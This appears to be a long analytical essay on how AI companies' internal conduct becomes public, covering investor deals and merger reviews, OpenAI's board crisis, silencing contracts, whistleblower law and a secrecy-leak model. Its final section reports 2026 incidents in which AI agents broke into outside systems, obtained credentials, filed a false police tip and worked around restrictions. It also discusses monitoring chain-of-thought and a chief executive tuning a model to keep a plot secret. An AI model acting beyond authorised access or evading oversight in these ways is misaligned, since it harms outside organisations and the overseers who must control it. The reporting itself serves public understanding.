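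The staff put Microsoft's publicly reported investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, and those in Anthropic at $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The AI developers had to spend a large part of each investment on their investor's cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. For example, if a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers, all but $1 billion returns to the investor as revenue.

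In return, the cloud companies received shares and some of the developers' revenue. To varying degrees, they also got rights to be consulted, access to the developers' technology, and data on how the models performed and how much computing power they would need. Some agreements allowed the partners to place engineers in each other's companies. The staff worried that these terms could make it hard for a developer to change suppliers and could help the cloud companies build competing products.

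For anyone worried about insiders, the reviews' most useful finding may be that information flows between AI companies and their cloud partners. If Anthropic's leaders diverted a lot of computing power to a secret project, Amazon or Google might notice the extra demand long before a regulator did. But the cloud companies might not know what it was for, and they would have no general duty to report it.

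The FTC staff combined or anonymised confidential details in their report, so readers often cannot tell which company agreed to what. The staff also said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Even so, Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the report only in part, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. Three days later President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman.

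### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

In 2024, the CMA examined Anthropic's partnerships with its two big investors, Amazon and Google, and found that it had no jurisdiction over either. Anthropic's UK sales and Amazon and Anthropic's combined share of any market were too small for a review of Amazon's investment, so the CMA didn't have to decide how much influence Amazon had. It concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

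| Review | Start | End | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI (CMA) | 8 December 2023 | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no control | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission) | January 2024 | June 2024 | No lasting control | No merger review |
| All three partnerships (FTC) | 25 January 2024 | 17 January 2025 | Investors gained revenue, information and some influence | Staff report, no ruling |
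| Amazon and Anthropic (CMA) | 24 April 2024 | 27 September 2024 | UK sales and market share too small | No jurisdiction |
| Google and Anthropic (CMA) | 30 July 2024 | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | No jurisdiction |

A lawsuit came closer than any of these reviews to making a company give up an asset. After the Justice Department won its case against Google's monopoly in internet search, it proposed in November 2024 forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it, and in March 2025 the department dropped the proposal. That month the New York Times reported, from legal filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no board seat. The FTC's staff had studied the same partnership for a year without publishing those terms.

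### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

A minority stake often escapes review because it gives the investor no control, or none that it has to report. In the United States, non-voting shares are generally exempt from advance notification. A buyer can also acquire no shares and instead hire another company's key staff and pay that company for a licence to its technology. The other company continues to exist, and American notification rules do not treat hiring employees or taking a non-exclusive licence as acquiring assets.

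In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business, so the hiring was a merger. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the arrangement a merger, but it was below the EU's thresholds for review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

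Google made a similar deal in August 2024, when it hired the founders of Character.AI and some of its researchers and reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence. The Justice Department was reportedly examining the deal by May 2025.

The British decision on Inflection shows that authorities can adapt. But the researchers had changed employers before the CMA decided that a merger had taken place, and someone who wanted to concentrate AI talent under one chief executive would care about getting the researchers.

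### Musk's companies in 2026

*The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* (Patel, 2026) suggests that SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 may have been structured in a way that let it bypass US federal merger review, though this is unconfirmed. US merger notification rules exempt deals between companies that the same person already controls. This makes sense if the aim is to stop rivals from combining, since one owner's companies are unlikely to compete hard with each other, but it is a much weaker protection against concentrated power because it exempts owners who already control more than one company.

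Smaller deals did reach the FTC. In March it cleared Tesla to convert its xAI investment into a small stake in SpaceX, Bloomberg Law reported. In June it cut short its review of Musk's purchase of a networking start-up, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Clears Elon Musk’s Acquisition of AI Networking Startup Mesh* (2026).

A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would have been much harder to complete. Musk has only about 20% of the votes at Tesla, and both companies appointed independent directors to negotiate because he runs both. Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* that holders of more than half of all Tesla shares would also have had to approve the deal. The European Commission and the Chinese authorities would have had to clear it too, and Beijing might have worried about SpaceX's work for the US military.

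American competition law looked like less of an obstacle. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official said that the risks were real, but that regulators tend to favour mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain because they can make the chain more efficient. According to *Why Musk wants to merge Tesla and SpaceX before Trump leaves office* (Euronews, 2026), Musk wanted to complete the merger during Trump's presidency. A founder who can choose when to propose a deal can do so when the officials in office are likely to approve it.

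No authority had to rule on the merger, because the companies called off their talks on 7 December. According to Stumpf's *Why The Tesla And SpaceX Merger Fell Apart*, SpaceX said in its filing that they could not agree on "price and other terms". Tesla also mentioned valuation, and neither company blamed regulators.

Musk lost nothing he already had when Tesla and SpaceX called off their merger. He still runs a company that is developing humanoid robots and another that trains frontier AI models. The two can cooperate by contract, although Tesla's directors have to consider shareholders who own no part of SpaceX. TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026) notes that Tesla sold SpaceX $626 million of batteries in the first nine months of 2026, and that the companies are working together on a project to make advanced chips.

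### The deals nobody attempts

Defenders of merger control can fairly object that a list of reviews leaves out the policy's main effect, deterrence. Lawyers advise clients against deals that authorities would block, and those deals never appear in any record. There is good evidence of such deterrence in general. In 2001 the United States raised its main notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, and the economist Thomas Wollmann found that mergers between competitors then became more common among the deals that no longer had to be reported. The prospect of review had evidently been deterring such mergers.

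Fear of an antitrust challenge may help explain why Microsoft, Amazon and Google bought stakes in AI developers but not the developers themselves. They had recently seen Nvidia abandon its purchase of the chip designer Arm, in February 2022, after the FTC sued. Other explanations are that a nonprofit parent controlled OpenAI and that Anthropic's founders wanted to remain independent.

If review did stop investors from taking control of OpenAI and Anthropic, it may have done more to prevent power grabs than any of the published decisions. Independent rivals give a government other companies to buy from, and they are capable of testing a supplier's models for secret loyalties. They also mean more chief executives who might try to seize power, but each would start with a smaller share of the world's AI.

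This kind of deterrence works only on people who need to make an acquisition. An insider who already controls a leading model, the computers it runs on and the staff who understand it could attempt a power grab without one.

### Record of the case

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon, Google and Anthropic | SpaceX and Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies did or hid | Microsoft gained material influence in 2019; OpenAI at first denied it to the CMA | Investors received information and commercial rights under largely confidential contracts | Discussed a merger that would have increased Musk's control over Tesla |
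| Delay to exposure | More than five years from the first investment to the CMA's finding | One to two years from the first large investments to the FTC's report | None for the proposal, since both companies disclosed their committees before agreeing a deal |
| Who revealed it | The CMA, from internal documents | FTC staff; later, a newspaper using legal filings | Musk and the companies |
| What followed | No order; the companies loosened the partnership themselves | No order; the Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stake | Talks ended over price and other terms before any authority ruled |

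## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: directors, employees, reporters and a trial

Many people at OpenAI already knew how much influence Microsoft had over the company, but British competition officials needed fifteen months and legal powers to find out.

Between 2023 and 2026, several people at OpenAI tried to restrain its leaders or tell outsiders what they had seen. They complained of dishonesty, hurried safety tests and contracts that bought silence, but none accused anyone of planning a power grab. Still, an insider who wanted to seize power would have to get past the same kinds of people, so it matters how these people fared.

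### The board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's directors were unusually free to remove their chief executive, because they ran a nonprofit that controlled the business and their duty was to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November four of the six voted to dismiss Altman. One was Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The others, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work for the company. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

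Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misinformed the directors about the company's safety processes.

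The public did not learn about the memo until 2025, when the reporter Keach Hagey described it. Sutskever confirmed it under oath that October, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also admitted that he had believed some of what Murati told him without checking it.

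Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive without him. When Altman came back, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

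The directors had identified a problem and responded with a power that nobody disputed. They lost because hardly anyone else knew what they knew. Singh's account of coups, in which people side with whoever they expect to win, fits that weekend fairly well. Each new signature on the employees' letter made Altman's return more likely and made it safer for the next person to sign, while the board gave undecided employees only one vague sentence of explanation.

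The staff may also have been right. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, security or finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot compare it with Sutskever's memo.

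Directors with proof of a crime would probably have kept more staff on their side. Even so, a board that wants to remove a popular chief executive seems to need evidence it can publish the same day. That evidence is hard to collect when the directors depend on a few frightened executives and don't dare ask anyone else.

### Contracts that bought silence

On 17 May 2024 the reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for some was worth millions of dollars. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

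Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. On 22 May Vox published company documents that contained it, some of which he had signed in April 2023. A day later OpenAI began releasing former employees from their promises, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

No other disclosure in OpenAI's history worked as fast. Piper had no legal powers, but she had documents, including one that Altman had signed and could not easily dispute. OpenAI also needed to keep and recruit researchers, who could all imagine receiving the same letter on their last day. People inside the company would have been less attentive to a discovery that threatened only the public.

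The agreements may also have broken the law. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. They said the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, then demanded answers from OpenAI. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024), he also cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful. No penalty over the agreements is publicly known.

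In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* prints in full. They asked companies to do the following:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
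- allow open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

Their main argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

OpenAI responded that it welcomed rigorous debate. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members. Altman sat on that committee until September 2024. Such a hotline is useful against a dishonest middle manager but much less useful against the chief executive.

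Kokotajlo also revealed that in 2022 Microsoft secretly tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India, as part of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman that Microsoft denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The test had been over for more than a year by then. In this case, information about how a company used a model before its release came from a former employee rather than a filing.

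Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, had first raised concerns with the board. After a major security incident, Aschenbrenner sent the directors a memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against espionage was too weak, and received an official warning for it. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner describes being questioned about loyalty to the company before being fired. OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a brainstorming document on safety, shared with three outside researchers for comment with anything sensitive removed.

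Former employees had more success in 2025, when OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Twelve of them asked a judge for permission to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and Fortune reported that several also signed an open letter opposing the change. Less than two weeks after that letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to stop the plan. The former employees were only part of a large campaign, and nobody can say how much they contributed. But they spoke before the plan was carried out and addressed officials who could block it, while Piper's sources and the Indian test's critics had neither advantage.

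### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk sued in 2024. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. Each side's lawyers could demand the other side's emails and question witnesses under oath, which neither Vox nor Toner could do.

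The September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever warned that Musk could "become a dictator" reached the public this way, seven years after they wrote it. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked in it why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Private notes that Brockman made that autumn also came out before the trial. He wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would have been a lie if they turned it into a company three months later. Sutskever's deposition added the memo and the reasons for keeping it from Altman.

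These papers address a possible power grab more directly than anything a regulator has published about OpenAI. In 2017 its founders discussed with each other which of them might end up in sole control of a superhuman AI, and each side suspected the other. OpenAI later became one of the most closely watched companies in the world, but the public couldn't read the exchange until two billionaires fell out.

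The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Michigan Public (2026) wrote that it "laid bare the fears and ambitions" of the founders. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose by adding a for-profit arm. Altman and the other founders testified that Musk had known of the plans all along (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and the jurors did not rule on the merits of the complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal. DW reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because the date by which Musk should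 have known enough to sue is a question of fact.

The court forced the disclosure of a great deal of information but did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. There are good reasons for time limits on lawsuits, since memories fade and defendants need to be able to plan. But the limits also benefit defendants who conceal harm for long enough, although the time usually starts to run only when the plaintiff could have discovered the harm. Few people could have paid for this lawsuit. Musk could, but he also owned a competing AI company, so the defence could easily attribute the suit to commercial rivalry.

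### Three researchers lose their jobs

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, the researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended itself on 9 October.

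CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied punishing anyone for speaking out. It did not say what the information was.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that the company fired the researchers for putting safety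 above its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being behind a leak to the press in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety committees. Their larger complaint is that OpenAI changed the rules without telling anyone. They write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company is "left guessing where the line is".

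At the end of the month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anybody else for raising concerns. The lawmakers added that two other employees had warned executives, months before the incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had left this out of an earlier reply to Casar.

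The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could ignore it, and no reply seems to have become public.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. Any company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and self-deleting messages make it harder to show that nobody did. But a cautious person would also use such messages to discuss a powerful employer, and Sutskever chose a disappearing email in 2023 for much the same reason. OpenAI has not published its investigation, so the public has two accounts and almost no documents to check them against.

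The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An OpenAI employee who is worried about a model and has a friend at an outside safety group knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after such contacts, but not exactly why. A sensible person in that position would say less. OpenAI could undo some of this effect by publishing precise rules, and the researchers asked for clear procedures.

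Some employees still speak publicly. In 2026, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed an open letter asking for the option to slow AI development down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it was fairly safe. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would sign an accusation.

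### What the law protects

AI employees in the United States now have some legal protection, but nearly all of it depends on what they report and to whom.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Whom the employee may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower rules | In force | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC; at listed companies, also a supervisor |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
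| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed; in a Senate committee in June 2026 | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and serious dangers even if lawful | Congress, federal authorities, a supervisor |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | National authorities, EU bodies; in some cases the public |

The SEC's rules are the oldest and the most generous. Someone whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money, and no company, listed or private, may use a contract to stop an employee from going to the SEC. Retaliation is harder to challenge because, since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, employees can sue under the main whistleblower law only if they told the SEC before the company punished them. A separate law protects people who report suspected fraud to their own bosses, but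 it generally covers only listed companies. Anthropic's employees therefore gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026, while OpenAI's postponed listing delayed it for its employees.

SB 53, one of the state transparency laws that Anthropic supported, comes closer to addressing the worries in the "right to warn" letter. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

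Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers violations of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed the backing of 22 groups. But the U.S. Senate's official record of the bill (2025) shows that it was referred to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the day he introduced it, and it was still there thirteen months later.

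European law is the only one of the four that clearly protects some people who go to the press. They normally have to report to an authority first and wait for it to act, but they may go straight to the press if the public faces imminent danger. It is less clear how a European court could help an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco.

A hypothetical case shows a gap in whistleblower protection. An engineer who maintains servers finds that the chief executive has ordered a private copy of the company's best unreleased model, which obeys only the executive and keeps no logs. This is alarming but probably legal. SB 53 might not apply, because the engineer's job is not safety and the model is still under the control of its developer's chief executive. At a listed company, the engineer might argue that the executive had misled investors about internal controls, but that argument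 would be hard to make at a private one. Grassley's bill would help, because the engineer could point to a danger to national security without having to name a broken law.

None of the American rules in the table would protect the engineer for calling a reporter or an outside evaluator. Korbak and his colleagues were in contact with evaluators, so a law that lists only public officials and supervisors might not have covered them. There is a case for such limits, because employees of AI companies know secrets that foreign spies want, and a rule that let anyone share them with any outsider would be reckless. A law could address most of that concern by also protecting disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who are bound to confidentiality.

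### How long a secret lasts

Employees can expose only what they know about. The physicist David Robert Grimes put numbers on this in Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper meant to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret. His formula is

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

*L* is the probability that the secret has leaked by the end of the period, *t* is the length of the period in years, *N* is the number of people who know, and *p* is each person's probability of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The exponential function is written exp, and exp(−*x*) shrinks towards zero as *x* grows.

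If each of *N* people keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*, and they decide independently, then all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak that year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this figure as a constant yearly rate of leaks, so the chance of no leak in *t* years is exp(−*t* × rate). For small groups, the chance of at least one leak in that time is close to *p* × *N* × *t*.

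Grimes's lowest estimate of *p* is 4.09 in a million. If 5,000 people know a secret, the chance of a leak in a year is about 2%, and over five years it comes to 9.6%. If five people know, the five-year figure is 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. His highest estimate is sixty times larger:

| People who know | Leak within five years, *p* = 4.09 in a million | Leak within five years, *p* = 245 in a million |
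|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |

The original paper contained a mistake that doesn't affect these figures. Grimes had applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die, and some of his curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader who signed as nmrqip compared this to dead patients coming back to life, since a leaked secret cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces the simple product with an integral, which adds up the changing rate over time. When *N* is constant, the two give the same answer. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, starts from the corrected version.

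The value of *p* is a much bigger problem. Grimes calculated it from three scandals that came to light: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, bad forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The estimate leaves out secrets that never came out, so it may be far too high.

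The estimate may also be far too low. Grimes counted the surveillance agency's entire staff of 30,000 as people who knew. If only 300 did, the same arithmetic gives a *p* a hundred times larger. He deliberately chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators, and argues that this outweighs the bias from studying only exposed cases. He may be right, but nobody knows the size of either error, and three scandals are very few to average over.

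The philosopher Kurtis Hagen also objects, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), that Grimes assumes any leak is enough to end a conspiracy. Several people had described the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but little happened until he brought proof. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Following the philosopher David Coady, Hagen adds that a plot needs secrecy only until it has worked. ITT needed a hundred days. On Grimes's lowest estimate, the chance that even one of 5,000 people would leak in that time is only about 0.6%.

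OpenAI's history suggests that its employees talk much more readily than this. The "right to warn" letter alone had eleven signatures from current and former staff, and the company had only about 770 employees half a year earlier. But the signatories were complaining about things that many colleagues could see, so the letter is weak evidence of how a few people chosen for their loyalty would behave. Even if one such person in a thousand talked each year, which is a generous assumption, a group of five would have a 97.5% chance of keeping their secret for five years.

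At OpenAI, the company seemed able to change *p*, which the formula treats as a fixed trait of people. The threat to vested equity made talking riskier for everyone at once, and the dismissals of 2026 probably did so again. Piper's article and OpenAI's retreat must have pushed *p* back up. Since one policy can silence a whole staff, adding employees helps less than the formula implies.

### When AI systems do the work

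If AI systems replace the staff a plot would need, as Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden expect, *N* could fall from thousands to the few people who give the orders. At a fixed *p*, reducing the number who know from 5,000 to five makes a leak over five years about 940 times less likely. The exact ratio is unreliable because *p* is poorly known, but a leak becomes less likely as fewer people know, whatever the value of *p*. Better whistleblower laws would not fully make up for this, because they make witnesses more likely to speak but don't increase the number of witnesses.

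One reply is that the AI systems might report wrongdoing themselves. A company running a million copies of a model that did so would seem to have a million potential whistleblowers. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press when testers gave it email access, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction to act boldly.

Copies of one AI model would not decide independently whether to report a plot, because they share the same training. If the model is the kind that stays silent, nearly all the copies may stay silent. By contrast, if each of 1,000 employees had a 1% chance of reporting a plot and decided separately, somebody would almost certainly report it. A chief executive can also do roughly the equivalent of trying out a coup on a model a thousand times and then adjusting its character, which is impossible with an employee. The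 chief executive can cut off the model's email as well.

Retraining a model to keep secrets may require help from people who would then know something was wrong, which brings *N* back up a little. An insider might also miss a case in which the model still refuses. These obstacles would probably matter most while humans still did much of the training, and would weaken as models took over that work too.

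Not everyone would want an AI that calls the police. A model has only part of the relevant information, and users can give it false evidence, so it would report innocent people. Anthropic itself warned that this behaviour could misfire. People might dismiss even a true report as another chatbot error, and Hagen's examples suggest that human witnesses without documents already struggle to be believed.

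A more modest arrangement looks better, in which one AI system reads every other system's records and sends what it flags to people outside the chief executive's control. This works only if the records are accurate. Researchers can currently learn something from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An order to hide something might appear there in plain words. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked on keeping that reasoning readable, and two of them were lead authors of a paper describing it as a fragile opportunity. According to their letter, Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in readability in OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI dismissed all three, who were among the people most qualified to tell outsiders whether its AI workforce could be monitored.

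### Record of the case

| | Altman's dismissal | Exit agreements | The founders' quarrel | Researchers' dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was done or hidden | Directors dismissed Altman without publishing their evidence | OpenAI threatened leavers' vested equity unless they promised silence | In 2017 the founders privately argued over control and leaving the nonprofit structure | OpenAI fired three safety researchers for reasons that remain disputed |
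| Delay to exposure | Six months for Toner's account; over a year for Sutskever's memo | At least 13 months from the papers Altman signed | About seven years | Days |
| Who revealed it | Toner; a reporter; Sutskever, under oath | Former employees and Vox | Musk's lawsuit | The Wall Street Journal, then the researchers |
| What followed | Altman returned within days and three directors left | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week; whistleblowers complained to the SEC | A jury found that Musk had sued too late | 20 House Democrats demanded answers; no public reply is known |

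## AI agents on outside systems, 2026: how late the public learned

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without being told to. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. METR's investigators came to OpenAI because of the break-in. By October, Anthropic had disclosed several cases in which its own agents acted on real systems without permission.

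No insider used any of these agents to gain power. But the incidents happened during tests and internal work, and the companies have since published many of the dates, so we can measure unusually well how late outsiders learn what a company's models are doing.

### What happened and when

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
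| Event | First unauthorised internet access, 26 May; break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | From April | January | 18 July |
| Company found it | Some staff saw signs in late May; security alert, 19 July | 24 July | August | By 7 October |
| Company told those affected | 21 July | 27 July | By 9 September | 7 October |
| Public learned | From Hugging Face, 16 July; from OpenAI, 21 July | 30 July | 9 September | 9 October |
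| Officials responded | Letter from members of Congress, 10 August; EU questions by mid-October | Letter from members of Congress, 10 August; EU questions by mid-October | No separate response known | Police statement, October |

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and a research model that it never meant to release did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It linked them to the incident on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

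By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself. According to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*, the company knew that an autonomous system was responsible but didn't know whose it was. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said afterwards that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". At the end of July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the agents had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI had first said.

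Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Within a day it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. In the worst of them, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with a contractor. The models' instructions described a sealed simulation, but it was not sealed. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

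Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs missed one of the four intrusions now known. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company came across the missed one, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. The first search missed the January intrusion even though Anthropic was apparently trying hard to find its models' break-ins.

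The Philadelphia case was much less serious, but the delay in reporting it was embarrassing. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police knew nothing until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

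Two days later, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most cases, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal impact and says it briefed the White House and notified each agency. The report names none of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

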